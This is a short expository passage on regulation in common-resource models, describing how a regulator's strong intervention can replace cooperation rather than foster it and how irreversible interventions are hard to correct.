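Strong control can also replace cooperation instead of producing it. In the model by Liu and colleagues, one stable outcome has an abundant resource, maximum intervention and no cooperators. The regulator restores the resource itself, but its penalties are too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. If it stopped, the resource would immediately start to decline.

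Some interventions are hard to reverse. An authority that is unsure whether traffic will damage a bridge can put up a barrier and remove it later if the traffic proves harmless, but if it demolishes the road, it cannot easily correct the mistake.
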